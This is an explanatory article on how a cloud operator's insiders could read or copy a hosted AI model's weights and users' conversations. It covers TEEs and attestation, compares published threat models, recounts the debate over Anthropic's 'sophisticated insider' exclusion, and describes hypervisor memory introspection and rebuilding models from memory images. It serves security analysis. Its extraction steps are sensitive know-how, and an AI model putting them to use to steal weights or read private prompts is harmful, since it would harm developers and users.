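# The cloud operator as adversary: what an insider at the hypervisor can read or change in a hosted AI model

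## Where a hosted model keeps its weights and conversations in readable form

When a user sends a question to a hosted AI model, a server in a data centre computes the answer and sends it back. The company that trained the model often rents its servers from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model runs inside a virtual machine on one of these servers. Privileged staff at the cloud company control the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and controls their memory.

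Two things on the servers are worth stealing or altering, the model weights and the conversation history. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the order and layout of the computations), make up the model. The conversation history is the record of a user's prompts, the model's answers and any text that outside programs supplied. The weights are one large set of files, the same for every user, which a server loads once and keeps in memory for as long as it runs. A conversation is small, belongs to one user, passes through several programs in a few seconds and may then be stored in a database. An insider could copy the weights without getting anyone's current conversations, or read the conversation database without getting any part of the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer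 Anthropic, says that a system can protect the data, the model or both, and that each needs its own design.

### The parties

A hosted model involves five parties. The user supplies prompts and files. The model developer trained the model and owns its weights. The inference provider runs the model as a service. The cloud operator, meaning both the company and its privileged staff, runs the physical machines and the hypervisor. The hardware vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, makes the chips.

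One company often fills several of these roles. A developer may run its own service on rented virtual machines, in which case the cloud operator only supplies the machines. On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud division AWS offers other companies' models, AWS is both cloud operator and inference provider. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to customers' prompts. AWS therefore holds both the weights and the conversations. However, AWS also has a setting under which Bedrock keeps inference data and shares it with the developer, and certain models require this setting. Microsoft fills the same two roles in its Foundry service. Some Foundry features store message history, and both software and Microsoft personnel may analyse prompts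 and answers for abuse.

An insider is a person whose job gives them access to the systems in question, and what they can reach depends largely on which company employs them. A support engineer at the inference provider might routinely read stored chats but have no access to the weights, while a technician at the cloud operator's data centre might have access to the weights but not the chats.

### One request from start to finish

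In an ordinary deployment, without the special hardware protections described later, the model's weights are encrypted in cloud storage. A separate system, the key management service, holds the decryption key and decrypts for callers on an approved list. When a server starts, before it receives any prompts, its software fetches the encrypted files, decrypts them and loads the weights into the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this transfer, over the network and then over the PCIe link between the server's main processor (the CPU) and its GPU, as a main cause of slow start-ups. A readable copy of the weights then stays in GPU memory until the server shuts down.

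The prompt is plain text on the user's device until the browser or app encrypts it with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections. Anyone intercepting the traffic then sees only ciphertext. This protection ends at the machine that decrypts the connection, which may belong to a company outside the five parties. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt connections to its US and European regional addresses, so Cloudflare's servers briefly hold the request in readable form.

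Next, software on the CPU converts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a fixed number. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method, byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer splits the prompt into words and each word into single characters. It then checks neighbouring pairs against a table of merge rules, joins the pair with the highest priority, and repeats until no rule applies. In the paper's example, the string "BPE" becomes two tokens, "B" (with a mark for the preceding space) and "PE". Anyone who has the table can turn the numbers back into text, so tokenizing does not hide the prompt. At this stage, both the prompt and its tokens are in ordinary CPU memory, where the inference provider's administrators and anyone who controls the hypervisor can reach them.

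The token numbers then go to the GPU, which first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill) and then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding). Every new token requires a pass through the model's parameters. To avoid repeating work, the GPU stores intermediate values for each processed token in a key-value (KV) cache, which can fill tens of gigabytes for long conversations. The cache holds values derived from the text rather than the text itself, but Noor and colleagues list the leaking of one customer's prompt to another among the risks of sharing it. During normal service, GPU memory holds both the weights and the working state of every conversation the server is handling.

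The model outputs its answer as token numbers, which the CPU converts to text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) notes that the conversion table is on the CPU even when the model's parameters stay on the GPU. An insider therefore doesn't need access to the GPU to read answers.

Sometimes the model outputs a tool call, a structured request for an outside program to do something, such as search the web or query a database. The inference provider's software recognises the request and sends it to the program, which returns text called the tool output. The provider's software adds this text to the conversation, tokenizes it and runs the model again. The query and the result are in plaintext in CPU memory on the provider's side, and again on the tool's own servers, which may be run by a different company using a different cloud operator. OpenAI warns customers that tool servers connected through MCP,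 a common standard for linking models to outside programs, are third-party services with their own retention policies.

Finally the server encrypts the finished answer and sends it to the user. What stays behind depends on the provider's settings. For businesses that call its models through an API, an interface for other software, OpenAI gave these periods as of November 2026:

| Store | Contents | Kept for | With zero data retention |
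|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs | May include prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, longer in some cases | Customer content left out |
| Responses API state | Response data | At least 30 days by default | Not stored |
| Conversations API | Conversation items | Until deleted | May still be stored |
| Prompt cache on GPU machines | KV cache, encrypted | At most 24 hours | May still be stored |

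Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. OpenAI grants it on approval and with exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier flags it as possible child sexual abuse material. While the server is handling a request, the prompt is in the same memory and in the same readable form whether or not the promise applies.

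### Why encrypting disks and networks is not enough

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption for the first two is now routine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data, describes protecting data in use as the new frontier. An ordinary processor needs data in readable form to compute on it. For a hosted model, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Disk encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, and TLS protects against an eavesdropper on the network, but neither does much against a person who can read the machine's memory while the model runs, partly because that memory often holds the keys for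 both.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers to produce a result that only the client can decrypt. It works on language models, and the engineering has improved quickly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, ran a 128-token prompt through all the layers of an eight-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Two months later, with a different implementation, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An unencrypted server processes such a prompt in a small fraction of a second.

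Those times cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer takes much longer. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server must refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole writing loop on the server so that the client could go offline. For GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, one generated token took 1,072 bootstraps and 544 seconds on an H100, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt. They calculated that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token at a context of 32 tokens. A hundred-token answer at that rate would take nearly two days, and the largest hosted models are far bigger.

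The systems from Fan and colleagues and from Kanpak and Unat both encrypt the user's prompt but leave the model's weights in plaintext on the server. A cloud operator running either system would learn nothing from the conversation but could copy the model.

Secure multi-party computation, another cryptographic method, divides the data among several parties so that none sees all of it. Fan and colleagues note that the parties must exchange large volumes of data throughout the computation, and that users must trust them not to collude. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of homomorphic methods at up to 10,000 times and concluded that protected hardware was the only workable option for language models. Lee and colleagues held in June 2026 that the cryptographic methods were too slow for interactive use, and the later timings above do not overturn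 that.

### Four levels of access

"The cloud provider can see everything" lumps together several kinds of access, which different people hold.

An administrator of the cloud account normally works for the cloud operator's customer, either the model developer or the inference provider, and uses web consoles without ever touching the hardware. This access is still enough to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how someone with a stolen AWS administrator account could find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, find the key that protects them, add themselves to the key's access policy, and decrypt the weights, all without reading memory. Account administrators can often duplicate machines or change security settings in the same way, and if the account also holds the conversation database, they may have access to that too.

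Engineers at the cloud operator, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, can control the hypervisor. The hypervisor allocates memory to virtual machines, and on an ordinary machine nothing stops it from reading that memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, the model developer's documentation for its own hosted service, states that without added protection the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory." This includes decrypted prompts, tool outputs, encryption keys in use, and the weights as they pass through on their way to the GPU. The account administrator's passwords and policies don't prevent this access.

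Firmware and management controllers lie lower still. Firmware is the software built into a machine's chips and boards, and some of it runs before any operating system starts. A management controller is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets staff restart, monitor and reinstall the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. This level matters because, according to the Consortium, a breach in any layer can get around the security of the layers above it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running protected workloads, the platform operator controls the worker machines, their firmware and the GPU's mode. The GPU's confidential mode is meant to keep the operator out, but the operator controls that setting, so someone else has to check that it is on.

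A technician may have physical access to the hardware without having any passwords. The Consortium says protected hardware should withstand basic physical attacks, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, monitoring the wires between components, or plugging a malicious device into a port. The Consortium generally treats long, invasive attacks on the processor itself, such as those using chip scraping or electron microscopes, as out of scope.

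These levels of access do not follow a strict order. The account administrator can decrypt stored weights without controlling the hypervisor, and a technician who can open the server may have no way to log in to it.

### Curious operators and malicious ones

A threat model covers both what an operator can access and what they are willing to do with that access. Researchers usually assume one of two kinds of behaviour. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") operator runs everything correctly but tries to learn from what it sees. Fan and colleagues, for example, define their server as one that follows the prescribed procedure but may use every ciphertext, key and public detail it observes to infer the prompt. A malicious operator may also depart from the procedure, for example by replacing the model with a cheaper one, changing a tool's result before the model processes it, or loading altered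 software.

Keeping data unreadable is enough against a curious operator. Against a malicious one, the user also needs integrity, which means some assurance that nobody changed the data or the program. Homomorphic encryption does not provide integrity by itself because, as the Consortium notes, it can keep data secret but cannot ensure that the server performed the correct operations. A dishonest server could run the wrong model on an encrypted prompt, and the client would decrypt a well-formed but wrong answer.

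I would expect most real cases to fall between the two definitions, because a company is not one person.

An honest cloud operator can still employ a dishonest engineer, so Cohere lists a privileged insider at the cloud provider, or at Cohere itself, among the attackers its design must withstand.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The hardware defence against this is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area designed to stop the hypervisor from reading or changing its memory. The Consortium defines a TEE as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Those parties can include the hypervisor, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the machine.

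A TEE can enclose a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found confidential virtual machines considerably easier to work with, though they require trusting a complete operating system inside the boundary. In both cases the processor encrypts the protected memory. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes keys that are generated in the processor and never leave it, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a host dumping the memory gets only ciphertext. A language model needs the same protection on the GPU, plus an encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. Otherwise the weights and prompts would be readable on the GPU or on the way to it.

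From a distance, a real TEE and a fake one look alike. Attestation is the check that tells them apart: a signed statement from the hardware saying which code a TEE is running. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that develops internet standards, calls the machine under examination the attester, the party that checks its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. Details vary between products, but a typical exchange runs as follows:

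1. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the firmware, operating system and program that load, producing a digital fingerprint of each.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key rooted in the chip. It includes a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
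5. If everything matches, the relying party encrypts its secret to that public key, and only the TEE can decrypt it.

For a conversation, the secret in the last step is the prompt and the relying party is the user's software, as in Cohere's *Remote Attestation*. For the weights, the secret is the decryption key and the relying party is the developer's key management service. A deployment can protect one without the other. For example, if it releases the weights only to an attested machine but decrypts prompts at an ordinary front-end server, it protects the model but not the conversations.

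Even when all of this works, the data owner must still trust at least the hardware maker and whoever is responsible for the code inside the TEE, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium. Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code handles data safely, so an approved program that writes every prompt to a log will pass. NVIDIA lists such logging among the things confidential computing does not prevent, along with side channels, which leak information through timing, memory-access patterns or other effects of a computation. The cloud operator can also still switch the machine off. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system, and that mature software for releasing secrets only after successful attestation is still lacking.

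## What published threat models assume about the cloud operator

Written threat models record whom a system's designers trust, what they trust them with, and which attacks they mean to stop. They are good evidence of what the designers assume, but weak evidence that the system is secure. A company can leave the cloud operator out of its threat model without any reason to think the operator harmless, or name the operator as an adversary without having built a defence that works.

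Published threat models make quite different assumptions about the operator, even when they use the same terms. Designers may trust the operator with confidentiality (not reading the data), integrity (not changing the data or the program), availability (keeping the service running), and physical custody (looking after the hardware without attacking it). When they declare an attack out of scope, they are in effect trusting the operator not to carry it out, because their design does nothing against it.

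### Five threat models side by side

The Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims for protected hardware to make it so hard for a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" (a pwner is someone who has hacked it) to reach data and code inside a TEE that trying is no longer an "economically or logically viable attack". The protection needed depends on the value of what is inside, so hardware that makes it pointless to steal one firm's sales figures may not be enough for model weights worth billions.

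Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker completely controls everything outside the TEE, including every machine, network and storage bucket that the service uses. Each party treats the others as attackers, so the developer distrusts the cloud operator and the user distrusts both. Their design still needs one guarantee from the operator, that the secret key behind attestation has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. They concede that outsiders can't easily verify the limits a cloud company places on its own staff. For AWS's Nitro system, which AWS designed to keep its operators out entirely, they point to a review by the security firm NCC Group.

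NVIDIA divides trust by role. The platform operator must keep the service available, launch machines correctly and run the platform as agreed, but should never hold unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory. The model provider cannot access the customer's stored data or logs, and the customer cannot read the weights. NVIDIA promises only to limit what privileged staff can see "through normal platform control". The promise excludes physical attacks and a corrupt administrator of the service that releases the keys. If the cloud operator also runs that service, the separation of roles offers little protection in practice.

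*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professionals, and SL3 cybercrime groups and insiders. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, SL4 and SL5 cover attackers from leading cyber-capable institutions up to the most capable nation-states. For these two levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. The trusted execution environment must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must originate and stay inside it, and the code must be specified, audited and signed in advance. At SL5, the developer should also employ experts to look for unknown flaws in all these components. The levels concern only weights, so a service could in principle reach SL5 and still leave its users' conversations readable.

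Academic designs often assume a less hostile operator. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Talaria, a system for hiding prompts and answers from the cloud provider that owns the model. They assume an honest-but-curious provider.

The table shows whether each design relies on the operator for each kind of trust.

| Threat model | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Physical custody |
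|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing Consortium | No | No | Not part of the definition | Only for long, invasive attacks on the chip |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | No | No, apart from honest signing by the hardware | Not covered | In part: they list physical attacks as a risk, but some such risks may be out of scope |
| NVIDIA | No | For a correct launch, which attestation then checks | Yes | Yes |
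| RAND, SL4 and SL5 | No | No | Not among the conditions | No |
| Huang and colleagues (Talaria) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five threat models relies on the operator to keep secrets, and none protects against an operator that switches the machines off. They differ on integrity and physical custody. Custody matters a great deal here because the operator owns the building, and a technician with a badge can open the rack. This physical access is what most distinguishes a cloud operator from other attackers. NVIDIA's and Talaria's threat models both exclude it, although physical attacks on protected hardware have worked in laboratories.

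### Talaria's case for an honest operator

In Talaria, a confidential virtual machine holds the conversation, and the client verifies it by attestation before sending anything. The provider's unprotected GPU holds the weights. The virtual machine disguises the numbers it sends to the GPU so that the GPU can do the heavy multiplications without exposing the text.

To disguise the intermediate values E, the virtual machine adds a random mask M and sends E + M to the GPU, which holds a weight matrix W. The GPU returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW, and the virtual machine subtracts MW to get the true result. The virtual machine has to know MW without knowing W, so during setup the GPU multiplies a fixed public matrix P by W and sends it the product PW. For each token, the virtual machine then picks a private random matrix S and uses the mask M = SP, so MW is S times the stored PW. In tests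 by Huang and colleagues, the most effective attack recovered over 97% of prompt tokens from undisguised values and 1.34% from disguised ones.

This procedure does not check the GPU's arithmetic. If the operator adds an error D to the product, the virtual machine gets EW + D and continues with that result. If the operator uses a different matrix throughout, including during setup, the subtraction still works and the client receives answers from another model. Integrity therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the operator is honest, for which the paper gives three reasons.

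One argument for assuming that providers will follow the procedure is that they have an economic and reputational interest in doing so, since customers would stop trusting a provider after any detected tampering. But Talaria gives the client no way to detect tampering. The same argument would also imply that providers won't read prompts, since being caught would lose them trust as well, yet Huang and colleagues assume that a provider will read whatever it can. The reputation at stake is also the company's, so a bribed engineer has much less of it to lose, and a hacker who has broken into the provider has none. The paper does say that it offers no defence against a compromised provider.

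The paper's next reason is that attestation and limits on the virtual machine's software already constrain both sides. That is true of the virtual machine, but the GPU that multiplies by the weights is outside it, and nobody attests the GPU.

The final reason is that earlier research makes the same assumption. Following this convention is fair in a research paper because it makes results comparable, but the convention is not evidence of how operators behave. Two of the paper's eight authors work at Tencent, which runs a large cloud business.

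The published equations also seem to let a merely curious operator learn part of the information in every undisguised vector without breaking any rule. The operator knows P because the virtual machine sent it. P has fewer rows than columns, so some non-zero matrix N satisfies PN = 0. Multiplying the disguised values by N removes the mask, since (E + SP)N = EN. The amount of information the operator learns depends on the size of P. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' argument that the mask is indistinguishable from uniform noise. The three attacks they tested come from earlier papers and were not designed for this mask.

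### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the "sophisticated insider"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model might be. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere, without Anthropic's monitoring.

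Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out Anthropic. It excludes states that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. "Basic" insiders, who have no such access, are within scope.

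Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. That version took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the launch. Anthropic had not said how many of its employees could access systems that process weights, and Greenblatt guessed that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. He also argued that a company that cannot defend against its own employees may not be able to stop cybercriminals, who typically break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Protection from cybercriminals was still part of the standard.

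According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by saying that theft of the weights contributed little to the dangers that had triggered ASL-3. He replied that people would steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had not been meeting the old standard, though he listed several ways it might have been. He was concerned that outsiders had no way to check, though he did not think the immediate danger was large.

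Greenblatt was writing about Anthropic's own employees. On cloud companies, Anthropic's report required third-party partners to have "equivalent security controls", including audit logs, approval for access, penetration tests and protections against insiders. It also listed attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply-chain threats. These passages treat partners as places an attacker might get into, and leave unclear whether Anthropic was promising protection from the partners themselves.

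### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud operators. He made the argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude.

Habryka based his argument on the text of Anthropic's policy, which promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The policy did exempt about ten elite groups, but he reasoned that these companies did not fit that exemption because an attack from inside their own data centres would not need state backing or unknown software flaws. If the three companies did count, many other organisations with similar skills would count too, and the total would be unlikely to stay near ten.

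Claude is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so copies of the weights must be in many ordinary data centres. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras there or access logs that the operator could not falsify. He argued that an espionage team with an order from a senior executive could edit a log, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing, and then work on that machine undisturbed. In his view, a competent team would not find it too difficult to extract the weights from a machine in its physical possession.

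The first part of Habryka's case is a reading of a public document, which anyone can check. The second is inference from outside, as he did not know how the machines were set up or what the contracts required. He took the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, published five months earlier, as a sign that data centres did not yet meet its recommendations, which is plausible but indirect. The Bedrock arrangement partly supports him, because AWS keeps the developers' software in its own accounts and some of its staff can therefore reach the model without breaking in.

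Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised one thing and was apparently doing another. He did not call its choice reckless, and he was not even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. Clinton replied by email that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

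Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the scenario was out of scope. The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can require the same controls at every cloud while promising nothing about the people there who have the most access. But the second answer holds only if an Amazon or Google executive counts as an "insider" of Anthropic.

Habryka thought this was an extreme stretch of the word "insiders". The five to fifteen people he had asked all took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. The policy lists "internal employees" among its attackers and covers partners' environments under a separate heading. Habryka also cited answers from Claude and Gemini, but these add little because a chatbot's reading of a policy depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Karnofsky thought a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported a broader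 reading. He also considered the category natural, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small and to vet them.

The size of the gap depends on the definition. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and those he asked had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky, however, did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected those who did to be fewer than the insiders at Anthropic.

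Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights, while Habryka was counting anyone who could physically or digitally get at the machines. The policy's wording, "access to systems that process model weights", is closer to Habryka's sense. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and, even after asking around, was not sure why the policy was worded that way.

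This created a problem for Anthropic's position. If "sophisticated insider" covers everyone who can reach the machines, the exclusion is very wide. If it covers only people with authorised access, the exclusion does not apply to a data-centre executive who lacks that access, and the promise about corporate espionage teams still applies. Karnofsky's remaining defence was a guess that, in practice, people who can log in to the same machines but lack permission for the weights would find them quite hard to extract. He added that he was not personally confident of this.

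Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. I think the wording supports him, because the policy names corporate espionage teams as attackers and never says that a supplier's staff count as insiders. Neither side produced evidence on whether the machines were actually vulnerable to such a team.

### Would a cloud company try it?

Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. His worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers was enough to stop them.

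Habryka also considered an attempt unlikely. He estimated a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of the work, and about a 6% chance that any of the three would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. Both figures are approximate guesses by one well-informed outsider, with no record of comparable cases to support them. They are also hard to test, because a year with no attempt would be the likely outcome under a 6% forecast, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a year with an undetected theft.

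The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this estimate was far too high, and put the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. He argued on Twitter that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, perhaps under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, that executives would go to prison, and that the company would probably be criminally prosecuted. He also argued that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain.

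Habryka replied that executives under pressure do sometimes commit felonies. He cited Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests and, in his view, had much less to gain. The threat of prosecution did not deter Volkswagen, but the company was caught, which supports Hodak's point.

Even if Hodak is right that the theft is very unlikely, Anthropic's promise could still be inaccurate, because Anthropic listed the kinds of attacker it would withstand without restricting the list to those with a strong motive. Habryka also noted that, if anything, the three cloud companies want the weights more than most companies do, whereas Toyota, for example, would have little use for them.

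### What Anthropic's 2026 documents say

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, dropping the fixed lists of required controls and separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, still counts corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders, defined the same way, as out of scope. It explains the exclusion more openly, stating that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The report lists the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds among the places where Claude Opus 4.6 runs, but its appendix on weight security does not say whether a cloud partner's staff are insiders.

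The appendix describes ten controls, with some details redacted. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, only Anthropic-managed devices can log in, and limits on outgoing traffic slow the transfer of multi-terabyte files. Most of these controls govern people who gain access through Anthropic's systems. Someone who controls the hypervisor or removes a machine from the rack does not need to log in, and a cloud operator runs much of the network that the traffic limits depend on.

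Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Under this recommendation, developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, so a cloud company that also builds frontier models could stop counting as an adversary by joining. The policy also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

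Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's nearer-term plans. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and making more use of bare-metal machines, which run without a hypervisor. Anthropic has no outside operator to defend against in its own data centres. It still has technicians on site, but they answer to Anthropic or its contractors. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. These measures address tampering, which the ASL-3 argument about theft did not cover.

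Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the weight security appendix among the parts that changed because of concerns about hacking. Another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but had not.

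Other developers face versions of the same problem. OpenAI rents machines from Microsoft and other cloud companies, so it too depends on people it does not employ. Google DeepMind runs its models mainly in Google's own data centres, so the developer and the cloud operator belong to the same company. Greenblatt judged in May 2025 that other developers' security commitments were weaker than Anthropic's, though he credited Google DeepMind with setting itself some security expectations.

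### When the threat is worth taking seriously

Hodak and Habryka disagreed mainly about a few quantities, and Habryka supplied numbers for most of them. In his hypothetical, at least 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on whether it has the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises its chance of having that model by at least ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

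If those limits are exact, the expected gain is 30% of 10%, or 3% of the company's market value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft pays only if exposure would cost less than 30% of that value. With a 50% chance, exposure would have to cost less than 6%. Hodak is in effect claiming that it would cost far more than either figure. This calculation also leaves out prison, which individuals would face while most of the gain went to shareholders.

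The value of the weights changes fastest. Karnofsky accepted that the threat could matter for more capable models. A model that its developer keeps to itself is an especially attractive target because a rival cannot pay to use it. According to thezvi, Anthropic had such a model by mid-2026, and it was somewhat more capable than the company's best released model.

A cloud operator's motive to steal a model's weights depends on whether it also competes with the model's developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so each could use stolen weights. But they also earn money by hosting Claude, and they would risk losing every other customer who trusts them with secrets if they stole from one. A cloud company that builds no models has less use for the weights, although its employees could still sell them.

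The theft of model weights can be detected after the copying as well as during it. To profit from stolen weights, a company would have to run or study them, which would involve engineers who might talk, and its next model might show suspicious similarities. The risk of later exposure is lower for an operator that reads conversations, because it can profit from a customer's plans without running anything that points back to the source.

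Legal and reputational risks deter a company acting as an organization, the case Hodak and Karnofsky had in mind, more than they deter a state that recruits a technician. A lone employee also risks prison, but does not need an executive's approval or have to care about the employer's share price.

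## What memory access yields on an ordinary virtual machine

An employee who controls the hypervisor can read a customer's memory with a technique that security teams have had since 2003. Virtual machine introspection means inspecting a virtual machine's memory and registers from outside, through the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum invented it for defence. An intruder who takes over an operating system can make it hide his programs from any scanner running on that system, but a scanner in the hypervisor reads the memory directly. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, note that even an intruder with full control of the virtual machine, or guest, cannot see the inspection. The customer cannot see it either.

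### Introspection, snapshots and live migration

From outside, a guest's memory is a long run of bytes with no file names or program names attached. To recover a list of running programs, for example, a tool has to know how the guest's operating system lays out its records. Researchers call this the semantic gap and have worked for years to close it. LibVMI is the standard open-source framework for interpreting guest memory this way. Someone looking for conversations can often skip this step, because a prompt in memory is ordinary text and a plain search may find it.

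Qu and colleagues say such a tool's basic functions should be to read memory and registers, pause the guest to get a consistent copy, and set traps on chosen pages of memory so that the watcher learns when a program touches them. Traps would be useful for capturing conversations, which may stay in memory for only a few seconds.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a guest's whole memory at one moment. Operators use snapshots for backups and debugging, so taking one is not suspicious in itself. Live migration moves a running guest to another physical server, for example before repairs. The hypervisor copies the memory while the guest keeps running, recopies whatever has changed, then briefly pauses the guest to send the rest. Routine maintenance can therefore send a complete copy of the customer's memory across the operator's network. Encrypting the transfer keeps out eavesdroppers, but the hypervisors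 at both ends can still read the memory.

All this applies only to ordinary virtual machines. On a confidential virtual machine, the hardware blocks the hypervisor's reads. Qu and colleagues had to put their inspection code into trusted firmware to let the owners of such machines inspect them.

### Finding a model in a memory image

After copying a virtual machine's memory, an insider must still rebuild the model from it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggested using forensic tools to find the weights in a virtual machine snapshot, but offered no measurements. In *AI Psychiatry* (2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues rebuilt models from the contents of memory. They intended the work for investigators, such as someone who must find out after a crash whether an attacker had tampered with a self-driving car's model.

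The tool takes one image of main memory and one of GPU memory. The weights sit in the GPU image as consecutive numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The software that runs the model keeps a record of each layer in main memory, with the layer's shape, its number of values and a pointer to their location. The tool finds the record for the whole model, follows it to the layer records, and uses their pointers to extract each layer's weights from the GPU image. It then loads the weights into a fresh copy of the model.

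The tool recovered all 30 models in the test, including every weight. Each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy on test data as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and nearly six hours and needed no prior knowledge of the model.

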